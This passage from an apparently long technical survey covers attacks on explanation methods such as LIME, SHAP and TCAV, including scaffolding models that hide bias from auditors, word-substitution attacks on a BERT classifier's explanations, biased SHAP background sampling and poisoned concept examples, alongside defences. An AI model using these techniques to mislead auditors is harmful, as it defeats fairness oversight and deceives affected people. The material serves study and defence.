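| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, German Credit | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

On COMPAS and German Credit, CAD-Defend brought the scores for attacked models close to or above those for honest models. Race also returned to the top of the COMPAS explanations. The repair was incomplete for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race appeared more often in second place but not in first.

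However, the correlation is only a rough guide. With two decoys on Communities and Crime, CAD-Defend scored LIME's explanations of the attacked model at 0.31 and those of the honest model at 0.16. Both models apply the same biased rule to real communities, so recovering that rule cannot account for the difference.

Carmichael and Scheirer also report that the repaired explanations were nearly identical to ordinary explanations of the honest models, with average squared differences between 0.00 and 0.05. Because this measure averages over all features, it can be small even when the error in one feature is large. In the earlier example of a successful attack on LIME, the coefficients of race and the decoy each moved by 0.42. With ten features, the average squared difference is 0.035, and with 100 it would round to 0.00. A value near zero therefore does not show that CAD-Defend recovered the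 right feature.

### Could the repair distort an honest explanation?

For the honest models, the repair left the correlation unchanged on COMPAS, but it lowered LIME's score on Communities and Crime from 0.21 to 0.16 and raised SHAP's score on the other two datasets. The effect therefore depends on the data. These one-feature rules are also an easy test, because the same feature matters for everyone.

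With a more realistic model, CAD-Defend could remove an important part of the explanation. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000, and between those limits rejects only applicants who have ever defaulted on a loan. If past default is one of many features, a query from the middle range will usually have neighbours with both decisions, so CAD-Defend will discard most such queries whatever the model answers. The remaining queries will mostly describe applicants with high or low incomes, for whom a past default makes no difference. The explanation would then attribute the decision almost entirely to income, even for an applicant whom the lender rejected because of a default.

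Filtering also removes SHAP's mathematical justification. If CAD-Defend removes some groups of features more often than others, KernelSHAP's regression is no longer guaranteed to return the Shapley values.

An auditor can limit this risk by running the explainer with and without the filter and examining the queries it removed. If the explanation changes a lot, those queries mattered, but the cause could be either that the model answered the explainer differently or that its decision was close. More neighbours from the relevant part of the data would help tell which.

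### Proving that LIME ran correctly

Another weakness is that customers often receive an explanation from the company and cannot check how it was made. The company could make its decisions with one model and explain another, or try several random seeds and choose the most convenient result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this without revealing the model's weights.

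The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a string that reveals nothing about the weights but would no longer match if the company changed them. The model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) is public. For each customer, the company then returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The proof covers these steps:

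1. The company and the customer each contribute a random number, and the company has to commit to its own in advance. The sum determines the perturbed samples, so neither side can choose them.
2. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and the answers to all the perturbed samples.
3. It shows that the company calculated the sample weights correctly and that the surrogate fits the answers almost as well as possible.

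Finding the best surrogate inside a cryptographic proof would be slow, so ExpProof only checks a proposed solution. LIME's fitting problem has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solutions give lower limits on any surrogate's error. If the proposed surrogate's error is within a small tolerance of such a limit, no other surrogate can be much better.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three credit and income datasets, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six trees. For the networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. For the forests, generating a proof took around two minutes with the recommended version of LIME. These models are very small. Each explanation also used only 300 perturbed samples, so its sampling error would be about four times as large as with 5,000. The proof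 shows that the company calculated the explanation correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that another random draw would give a similar one.

The guarantees do not rule out scaffolding because the complete scaffolded model $e$ is a single, fixed function. The company can commit to $e$, use it for every decision and run LIME on it as the protocol requires. In the two-feature example, the proof would confirm the misleading explanation that attributes the decision entirely to the decoy. The joint random number does not prevent this, since the company's detector only has to recognise LIME's general type of noise, which the public settings describe.

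If the model's architecture is public, an auditor might see a separate detector attached to two rules. The company could hide this by training one ordinary-looking network to imitate the whole scaffolded model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot prevent manipulation built into the model, and suggest combining it with a cryptographic proof of training. This proof could show that the company used the declared training procedure. An auditor would still have to examine the data, because the company could add artificial records labelled by the harmless rule and train on them in the normal way.

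### What a finite number of queries can establish

Customers who receive only one decision and one explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is true. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to someone refused entry to a club. The bouncer may turn the person away because of their skin colour but blame their shoes. Unlike an auditor who runs LIME, the person has to rely on the bouncer's explanation.

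A company can hide discrimination in any yes-or-no decision. It decides with a discriminatory model, then finds a second model that ignores the protected features but gives this customer the same decision, and explains the second model instead. Such a model always exists, because exactly half of all possible models that ignore the protected features agree with any given decision. The explanation is consistent with everything the customer knows, so the customer can't detect the lie, however carefully they read it.

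An auditor can expose such a model with several queries. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs that match on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one such pair proves that it uses a protected feature. They also prove that every model that uses a protected feature has at least one incoherent pair. An auditor who tested every possible input would therefore always find one, but testing them all is rarely practical.

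To estimate how many queries an auditor would need, they trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as protected. They then replaced these values in real profiles with values from other profiles. Replacing all four changed 4.25% of decisions on average, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. If each pair independently has a chance $p$ of being incoherent, the number of pairs that gives a 99% chance of finding one is

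$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

This comes to 107 pairs for all four features and 1,704 for sex and marital status. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% it states. One customer may not be able to test that many pairs, particularly if the company limits queries, but a regulator could.

The same test works well against a simple scaffolding attack. The auditor takes a real person's record and changes only the sensitive feature. If the company's detector misses the altered record, the biased rule reverses the decision. If the detector catches it, the harmless rule decides instead, and if that rule is unrelated to the biased one, its decision differs from the original about half the time. At least half the pairs are therefore incoherent even with a perfect detector, and testing seven pairs gives a 99% chance of finding one. If the harmless rule agrees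 with the biased rule for 95% of people, the auditor needs 90 pairs for the same chance.

A single incoherent pair is enough, so the auditor does not have to estimate what a normal answer looks like, unlike with CAD-Detect. But the auditor has to know which features to test and be able to change them. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found up to 893 features for ad placement on Facebook, and a company may not disclose the full list. The test also misses a model that discriminates through a proxy such as postcode, unless the auditor counts the proxy as a protected feature. Finding no incoherent pair makes frequent discrimination unlikely but does not prove that the model never uses the feature.

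Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue much more broadly, in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that explainers with only query access can never certify fairness. They call explanations fair if people who match on all relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group. They reason that any explainer with only query access gives identical explanations for at least one pair of models, one fair and one unfair.

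The claim does not follow from their definition, which judges a model only by its explanations. If two models have the same explanation for every person, both meet the definition or both fail it. The two models could instead have the same overall mix of explanations, but for different people. An auditor who knows which explanation belongs to which person could then tell the models apart.

The argument makes more sense if fairness refers to the model's decisions about real people. The proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on the inputs it receives in use. This is possible only where the two sets of inputs differ, as they do in a scaffolding attack, because the model has to give the same answer to any input that is in both. The argument therefore shows that a limited set of queries cannot reveal what a model does on other inputs, which is weaker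 than showing that query access can never settle the question. If there are finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them would settle whether the model's decisions depend on a protected feature.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that fairness is a causal question that cannot be answered from observational data without further assumptions, since each person belongs to only one group. This is true of questions about a person's life, such as what income an applicant would have had as a member of another race. But an auditor with query access can change the race recorded in the application, leave the income as it is, and see whether the model's decision changes.

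## Can LIME and SHAP be misled by altered data when the model is unchanged?

Altered data can change a LIME or SHAP explanation even when the model is unchanged and was not built to deceive. Someone can edit the input so that the attributions change but the model's decision stays the same. Someone who controls SHAP's background data can change what SHAP compares the input with. The new explanation may still be correct for the edited input, or for a comparison that the auditor did not intend.

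### How much explanations differ between similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Their local Lipschitz test searches around an input $x$ for the neighbour $x'$ whose explanation differs most for its distance:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

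Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the neighbourhood, which was 0.1 in the experiments. If two inputs are 0.05 apart and two features swap attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is about 5.7. No single ratio is right for every application, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to compare methods. For categorical data such as COMPAS, where tiny changes make little sense, they search only among real records.

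LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier on a two-feature dataset. Their explanations of a neural network on the same data varied considerably between neighbouring inputs and often disagreed with each other. In a dataset of Boston house prices, a search found nearly identical inputs with clearly different explanations. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the network's confidence but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that explainers that perturb inputs are less stable than those that use gradients.

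The test does not separate the effect of changing the input from LIME's random variation. Suppose LIME explains ten features and each coefficient has a standard error of 0.01. Two runs on the same input then typically differ by a total distance of about 0.045. Dividing this by an input distance of 0.01 gives a ratio of 4.5, even if the input change had no effect. However, the search tried only 40 candidates per input for LIME and SHAP, so it may have missed larger differences.

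A low ratio, like agreement between repeated runs, does not show that an explanation is accurate. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP was the most stable method by this test on two simple kinds of classifier. LIME appeared the least stable overall, but its explanations were the most accurate.

### Replacing words in a text

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) introduces XAIFooler, an attack on LIME that replaces words with near-synonyms, because even a minor edit to a text replaces a whole word. In one example, a classifier predicted peptic ulcers from a patient's description of their symptoms. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" left the prediction unchanged, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in LIME's explanation.

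The altered text has to meet four conditions:

- The classifier still predicts the same class.
- The text keeps a minimum similarity in meaning to the original, as measured by software. Each new word also has to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in meaning.
- No more than 10% of the words change, although short texts may have up to three changes.
- The words that LIME originally ranked highest stay in the text, since deleting them would trivially remove them from the explanation.

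XAIFooler tries replacements for the remaining words and keeps those that make the new explanation less like the old one. It compares the two rankings using rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}.$$

$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words in each ranking, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the highest ranks. With $p=0.8$, swapping the first two words lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by only 0.004. The search therefore concentrates on the words a reader is most likely to notice.

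Burger and colleagues attacked three language models on film reviews, descriptions of symptoms, and short texts labelled for gender bias. To control for LIME's randomness, they measured how much its explanations changed when the text stayed the same. They also replaced random words. The table shows the results for BERT, one of the three models.

| | Film reviews (top 5 words) | Symptoms (top 3) | Gender bias (top 2) |
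|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rank, text unaltered | 5.66 | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| Change in rank, random replacements | 6.80 | 2.49 | 1.38 |
| Change in rank, XAIFooler | 11.44 | 4.75 | 2.10 |
| Top words kept, text unaltered | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Top words kept, random replacements | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Top words kept, XAIFooler | 72% | 74% | 71% |

Across all three models and datasets, XAIFooler moved the top words about 2.3 times as far as LIME's randomness did. It had less effect on which words appeared at the top. For film reviews, an average of 1.4 of the top five words dropped out after the attack, compared with 0.85 when the text stayed the same.

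Even this difference may overstate the attack's effect. XAIFooler runs LIME on many altered texts and keeps the one with the most unusual explanation, which may be partly due to chance in LIME's random sampling. The chance effect would disappear if LIME were run again on the chosen text. An ordinary rerun of the original text involves no such selection, so it is not a fully equal control.

The edits also made the texts less natural. The average similarity in meaning stayed at 0.89 for BERT, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 12 to 49 for the symptom descriptions. Random replacements raised it to 79. A human reader might notice some of these edits, especially when comparing them with the original.

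Anyone who writes or edits a text could attempt this attack without seeing the model's weights, but they would need to query the classifier and run LIME many times. This took about three to nine minutes per text on the two datasets of short texts. The author of a hateful post, for example, might use the attack to mislead a human moderator about why a classifier flagged the post. In a test on 300 hateful tweets, XAIFooler often pushed the explanation's top-ranked word out of the top two.

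A failed attack is weak evidence that an explanation is stable, because a better search might have succeeded. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that earlier studies of LIME used procedures similar to TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers' predictions. It tests other search methods.

### When a changed explanation is correct

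The same prediction can have different causes in two similar inputs. Suppose a model takes three features, $r$, $u$ and $c$, and returns $r$ when $c$ is 0 and $u$ when $c$ is 1. If $r$ and $u$ are both 1, changing $c$ from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1 but changes which feature determines it, so an explanation that moves from $r$ to $u$ is correct.

In one of Burger and colleagues' tweets, XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", a word already in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. Some of that increase may be real, because LIME removes every occurrence of a word together and was now measuring the effect of two occurrences instead of one.

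An auditor can check whether LIME's new ranking is misleading by deleting the demoted word from both versions of the text and comparing how much the model's output changes. If the word matters equally in both, LIME has misled the reader about the altered text. If it matters less in the altered text, the new ranking may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour. Burger and colleagues leave to future work how the model and LIME interact to produce the instability.

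It also depends on the explanation's purpose whether such changes are a fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. A developer debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures needs one that focuses on features the classifier uses consistently, even if that makes the explanation more stable than the model.

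### Explaining several nearby inputs

An auditor can generate explanations for several paraphrases of a text, or several slightly different versions of a table row, and report how much the attributions vary. If an attacker carefully chose one wording, its explanation may differ from those of other wordings. This check requires more queries, and the auditor has to choose variants that mean the same thing.

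Sampling more widely around each input also makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data. The explanations of two inputs differ by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the inputs, where $G$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. Doubling the spread halves this limit, but each explanation then describes a wider region and may miss what matters for the original input.

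Combining different explainers is another option. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek describes an attack that changed one method's explanation of an image, but the average of three other methods' explanations was more resistant. However, the attacker targeted only the first method and could try to target the average instead. Combined explanations can also be hard to interpret because explainers often disagree even without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

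### Moving SHAP's reference point

SHAP measures how an input differs from the background data, so changing those data can change the attributions without changing the input. A model with one feature, $f(x)=\alpha+\beta x$, shows why. SHAP gives that feature the whole difference between the model's output and its average output over the $B$ background inputs:

$$\phi=f(x)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_b f(b)=\beta\,(x-\bar b).$$

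The constant $\alpha$ cancels out, and $\bar b$ is the background mean. In a linear model with several features, the same formula applies to each one. For example, suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000:

| Mean income in the background data | SHAP's attribution to income |
|---|---|
| $60,000 | −0.20 |
| $42,000 | −0.02 |
| $30,000 | +0.10 |

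The model and the applicant's score are the same in every row, and each attribution is correct for its comparison. The applicant's income lowers the score compared with people who earn $60,000, but raises it compared with people who earn $30,000. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the reference data along with the attributions. The explanation becomes misleading if a company uses the second row and claims that the background data represent all its applicants.

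The company that supplies the background data, an analyst who prepares them, or an outsider who can edit the stored records can do this. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. The SHAP software usually draws 100 records at random from a larger background dataset. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the mean of 100 records has a standard error of $3,000, and a shift of that size changes the attribution by about 0.03. Moving the mean from $60,000 to $42,000 would take a shift of six standard errors, so someone would have to select or alter the records deliberately.

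A few altered records also have a limited effect. SHAP computes each attribution as an average over the background records. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a comparison with one record gives an attribution between −1 and 1, so replacing 5 of 100 records can change the average by at most 0.1.

Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, present an algorithm that changes SHAP explanations by perturbing tabular data. It works with any model, and they tested it on healthcare and finance tasks. They suggest that honest users could also apply it to check how stable their explanations are. This work follows *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, in which Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) altered data to change partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output varies with one feature.

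### Selecting background records that hide a feature

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) study a company that selects real records instead of altering them. In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model treats two groups differently and wants to know whether it uses the sensitive feature directly. SHAP compares people from one group with background records from the other. Averaged over both groups, the attributions add up to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. The company gives the auditor only a sample of full records, citing privacy, but the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone.

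The auditor can compare the model's outputs for the sample with those for the full list, and a large difference would suggest selective sampling. In the one-feature income model, this would expose a large shift in the background mean because the score depends only on income. With more features, choosing different people with the same output can still change the attributions.

Suppose a lender approves every man with a steady job and everyone with large savings. It rejects a woman who has a steady job but no savings. She differs only in sex from a man with a steady job and no savings, so SHAP gives sex an attribution of −1 when it compares her with him. When it compares her with a man who has both a job and savings, SHAP gives −0.5 each to sex and savings. If the background contains equal numbers of these two kinds of men, the average attribution to sex is −0.75. If the lender includes only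 men with savings, the attribution shrinks to −0.5. This selection can't be detected from the model's outputs on the background, because the lender approves both kinds of men.

This kind of selection depends on interactions between features. In a linear model, the sensitive feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two groups' values. Every background record has the same value for that feature, so choosing different records would not change the attribution.

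Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks and tree-based models. The median reduction in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90% on COMPAS and on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and about 50% on census income data and on Communities and Crime. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the company's selection of records. However, the tests compared only the model's outputs, and the company chose the records with those tests in mind. The results do not show that a comparison of all the features would also fail.

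The same tests often detected Baniecki and Biecek's 2022 method, which can produce unrealistic records. On the marketing and community data, they detected the manipulation quickly. They detected it less often on the census data, but the largest reduction there was only about 15%, even after two and a half hours. Baniecki and Biecek had not required the altered data to stay close to the original, so this task was harder than theirs.

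The company is also limited in what it can hide through selection, because the attributions still have to add up to nearly the same difference between the groups. Hiding one feature therefore shifts importance to others. When Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender, relationship and marital status together, they considerably reduced two of the three attributions, but the other stayed about the same or grew slightly. They tested only the version of SHAP that ignores links between features when it fills in missing values.

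In this scenario, the attribution is correct for the selected records but wrong as an estimate for the whole group. The auditor can prevent this selection by choosing which records to receive. If the company first gives every record a fixed number, the auditor can draw numbers at random without seeing the rest of the data. The auditor should then submit the records to the model and check that the outputs match the original list. This check would miss invented records whose outputs match, so the auditor may also need to compare some records with the original documents.

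Le Merrer and Trédan's test for incoherent pairs needs no background data. In the lending example, changing only the rejected woman's recorded sex leads to approval, which shows that the model uses sex directly.

How a company encodes its data can also affect explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that common choices, such as grouping ages into bins or encoding race in a particular way, can change a feature's importance and obscure discrimination. An auditor could compare several reasonable encodings. The effect is not always large, as Patel's census experiment showed for age.

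### What stability bounds guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that small changes to an input cannot change an explanation much. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, consider explainers that measure what happens when features are missing. For SHAP with background values drawn independently of the known features, they prove that

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

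Here $d$ is the number of features, and $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply its output can change anywhere. A smoother model has a smaller $L$ and so a stronger guarantee. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) had already proved a bound with the same factor, $2\sqrt d\,L$. That bound allows a small share of input pairs to exceed the limit on the model's slope.

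The guarantee can be very loose. A linear model with 25 features, each with a coefficient of 0.1, has $L=0.5$. If the input moves by a distance of 0.1, SHAP's attributions move by 0.01, but the bound allows a change of 0.5. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative because they use the model's steepest slope anywhere rather than its slope near the input.

The bound also doesn't apply to every model. A decision tree's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so no finite $L$ exists for the random forests in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments. Replacing a word is not a small numerical step, so the bound is of limited use for attacks on text. An auditor with only query access can find steep places in a model but cannot prove that no steeper ones exist.

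A developer can lower $L$ through weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights. Lin and colleagues found that this made SHAP's explanations more stable on wine-quality data and handwritten digits. Weight decay may help prevent attacks that alter the input, but an outside auditor cannot apply it to a finished model.

Using realistic replacement values, as conditional SHAP does, protects against scaffolding but may leave SHAP more sensitive to edited inputs. As in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' theorem, the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs cannot affect the explanation. However, $L$ in the bound becomes $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the model's output and $M$ measures how quickly the likely replacement values change with the known features. This weakens the guarantee for altered inputs unless the features are independent, in which case $M$ is 0.

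These theorems cover changes to the input or the model, but not to the background data. Other papers give guarantees in more specific cases. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves limits on how much an attack can affect its attributions, but only for models that combine predictions from many random subsets of the features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that SHAP meets several stability conditions only if the model is smooth, the background distribution is regular enough and the estimation procedure is stable.

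Other recent methods report uncertainty instead of proving a limit. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each attribution a range of values it could take if a few unlabelled records were added to the training data. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeats the analysis on resampled data and favours features that are consistently important, which takes more computation than a single run. Neither method can correct for biased selection if the company supplies the records, because resampling a biased set usually reproduces its bias.

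## Can small changes to concept examples change what TCAV reports?

When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they also tested whether altered images could mislead it. They made two kinds of image that a network wrongly classified as zebras. One was almost pure random noise, and the other was a photograph of something else with changes too small to see. Real zebra photographs had a high TCAV score for stripes, but the altered images had a different pattern of scores. Kim and colleagues suggest recording each class's usual scores for many concepts and treating unusual ones as a warning, though they do not present this as a complete defence. Their test was easy because they made the altered images with a single adjustment towards the class "zebra". An attacker who knew about the warning could also try to imitate the usual scores.

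Two later papers study the same kind of alteration. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) measures how far altered test images move away from a CAV, and *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examines how the concepts in a network's layers change when it classifies altered pictures of fire trucks as taxis. In all three cases, the attacker changes the images under study but not the examples that define the concept. Changing those examples instead can do more damage, because it can make an important concept look unimportant, or an irrelevant one look important, without any change to the network or the images it classifies.

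### Why a few pictures matter so much

A user may test dozens of classes with one set of striped pictures, so Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, describe the concept examples as a single point of failure. Altering one zebra photograph out of 100 changes the TCAV score for stripes by at most 0.01, but altering the striped pictures can change the CAV's direction, which affects the result for all 100 photographs and for every other class tested with the same pictures.

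Brown and Kvinge assume the attacker can read and change the concept examples, either before or after the user collects them. The attacker also needs a copy of the network, or a similar network, but does not have to change the original.

An attacker who changes concept examples may want to make a sound model look faulty, whereas in a scaffolding attack the model's owner hides a fault. Brown and Kvinge give the example of an outsider who wants to discredit a sound classifier of stop signs. The outsider could make "red" appear unimportant to the classifier, or make "blue sky" appear important, and users might then withdraw the classifier. An owner who supplies an auditor with concept examples could also use the method to hide the role of a concept such as gender, although Brown and Kvinge did not test it on such a concept.

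### How the attack moves a CAV

Brown and Kvinge call their method token pushing, because they refer to concept examples as tokens. The attacker changes each picture $x_i$ so that its activations in a chosen layer $l$ move towards a point $\mu$:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl\|f_l(x_i+\delta)-\mu\bigr\| .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the picture, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any colour value may change. In the untargeted version, $\mu$ is the average activation of unrelated images, so the concept examples no longer resemble any particular concept. In the targeted version, $\mu$ is the average activation of examples of another concept.

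The attacker finds the change by projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels in small steps and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Brown and Kvinge used 20 steps and a limit of 8/255, so each colour value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The effect of the targeted version is easiest to see with a CAV that points from the average activation of the non-concept examples to that of the concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that this CAV has nearly the same direction as one from ridge regression with a large penalty. Their own attack on TCAV works through the non-concept examples rather than the concept examples.

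Suppose a layer has two neurons. Random pictures have an average activation of $(0,0)$, pictures of corgis $(0,4)$, and pictures of honeycombed textures $(4,0)$. For a photograph of a honeycomb, let the gradient of the "honeycomb" score be $(1,-0.5)$. The attack moves the corgi pictures in a straight line towards the honeycombed textures:

| Share of the distance moved | Average activation of corgi pictures | CAV for "corgi" | Derivative for the honeycomb photograph |
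|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | −0.50 |
| One third | (1.33, 2.67) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0 |
| One half | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.35 |

The derivative becomes positive once the average has moved more than a third of the way, so the TCAV result can change while the attacked pictures still look like corgis to the network.

The untargeted version must work differently. Brown and Kvinge drew both the unrelated images and the non-concept examples at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the two sets have roughly the same average activation. Moving the striped pictures straight towards that average would shrink the difference between the two groups' average activations without changing its direction, so in the simple case above, the CAV would keep its direction until the difference disappeared.

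However, the same error turns the CAV further when the striped and random averages are closer together. Suppose striped pictures have an average activation of $(3,4)$ and random pictures $(0,0)$, and that a small error adds $(0.4,-0.3)$ to the striped average. This turns the CAV by about 6 degrees. If the attack has first moved the striped pictures 90% of the way to the random average, the same error turns it by 45 degrees. For a zebra photograph with the gradient $(-0.5,1)$, the derivative along the CAV is then −0.35, compared with 0.40 when the same error occurs without the attack. The error could come from the chance choice of pictures or from the perturbations, which do not move every picture in exactly the intended direction.

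### Stripes and zebras

The main experiment tested InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each concept, Brown and Kvinge used 40 pictures from a collection of textures. They calculated $\mu$ from 1,000 random photographs. Each result is an average over 70 runs, each of which compared the concept examples with a separate set of 50 random photographs.

They report the magnitude version of the TCAV score for all images the network classifies as zebras. They also added ordinary Gaussian noise to the striped pictures to compare it with the optimised changes. The table shows the score for the stripes concept on zebras in four layers, from earlier to later.

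| Striped pictures | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| After an attack on the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Lowest score after an attack on any layer | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

At mixed3b, the attack lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.39, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.62. Noise produced more than half of the total reduction, so a reader who saw only the clean and attacked scores would overestimate what the optimisation added. The evidence for the attack is much stronger at the other layers, where noise accounts for a fifth of the reduction at mixed3a and only about 5% at mixed4a and mixed4b. Brown and Kvinge do not state how strong the noise was, which makes the comparison less informative, because noise much weaker or stronger than the attack's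 limit would not be a fair baseline.

The attacker does not need to know which layer the user will examine. For each of the four layers, an attack aimed at another layer lowered the score at least as much as an attack aimed at that layer. For example, the score at mixed4b fell to 0.42 after an attack on that layer and to 0.18 after an attack on mixed4d, two blocks later. At every layer, even the least effective attack left the score well below the score with noise.

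The scores also became less certain. At mixed3b, the reported margin was ±0.01 for unaltered pictures, ±0.02 with noise and ±0.10 after the attack on that layer. This fits the explanation that chance affects the CAV more when the difference between the two groups is shorter. An auditor could treat an unusually wide margin as a reason to check the examples, but a poorly chosen concept could also produce one.

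TCAV's significance test offers little protection because it changes only the random pictures between runs. Every run uses the same altered striped pictures, so averaging over 70 sets does not remove their effect. The test may even help an attacker who wants to make a concept seem irrelevant. If stripes fail the test, a user will probably conclude that the network ignores them, but the result could also mean that the CAV no longer represents stripes.

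The attack's effect varied with the class, concept and layer. Brown and Kvinge tested the concept "scaly" on four kinds of snake. For green snakes, the attack lowered the score only slightly at layer mixed3b but much more at mixed4a. They also tested another network, ResNet-18, on bird photographs with concepts such as bill shape, and the attack again changed the scores considerably for Brewer's blackbird.

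The attack also changed the results of relative TCAV, which compares two concepts directly by using examples of one as the non-concept examples for the other. Before the attack, stripes were more important to the class "zebra" than dots or zigzags. After it, dots appeared far more important than stripes in all the layers shown. Zigzags also appeared more important than stripes, clearly in one layer and slightly in two others.

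### Making corgis important

For the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge used pictures of Pembroke Welsh corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures, concepts that should have nothing to do with honeycombs. They altered the pictures to move their activations towards the average activation of honeycombed textures, then used them to explain why InceptionV1 classifies images as honeycombs. The scores of all three concepts rose in every layer they plotted. A user who trusted the result would conclude that the network relies on the corgi concept to identify honeycombs.

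This attack's effect is harder to attribute to general fragility, because there is no reason to expect random noise to move corgi pictures towards honeycombs in particular. But Brown and Kvinge did not report a noise baseline for this attack, and noise could also raise a score if the original was unusually low.

The attack altered all 40 concept examples, and it would probably work less well if the attacker controlled only some of them. In the two-neuron example, the average has to move a third of the way to the honeycombed textures before the derivative changes sign. An attacker who could alter only 10 of 40 pictures would fail even if they moved each one all the way, because the average would move only a quarter of the way. Mixing pictures from several independent sources could therefore limit the damage.

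### Other networks and another method

Perturbations made for one network can also mislead a user who examines another. Brown and Kvinge altered striped pictures using InceptionV1, then used them to explain two other networks, the compact image classifier MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, which has a very different internal structure. The TCAV score of stripes for zebras fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers they tested and in four of five transformer blocks. Brown and Kvinge describe this transfer as moderate. There are no noise baselines for these two networks, so it is unclear how much of the fall required optimised perturbations rather than random noise.

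The noise baseline matters even more for faceted feature visualisation, the other method they attacked. Ordinary feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates one neuron. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs, so the faceted version uses a CAV to steer the image towards one concept:

$$\arg\max_x\; f_{l,i}(x)+v_C^l\cdot\bigl(f_l(x)\odot\nabla f_{l,i}(x)\bigr).$$

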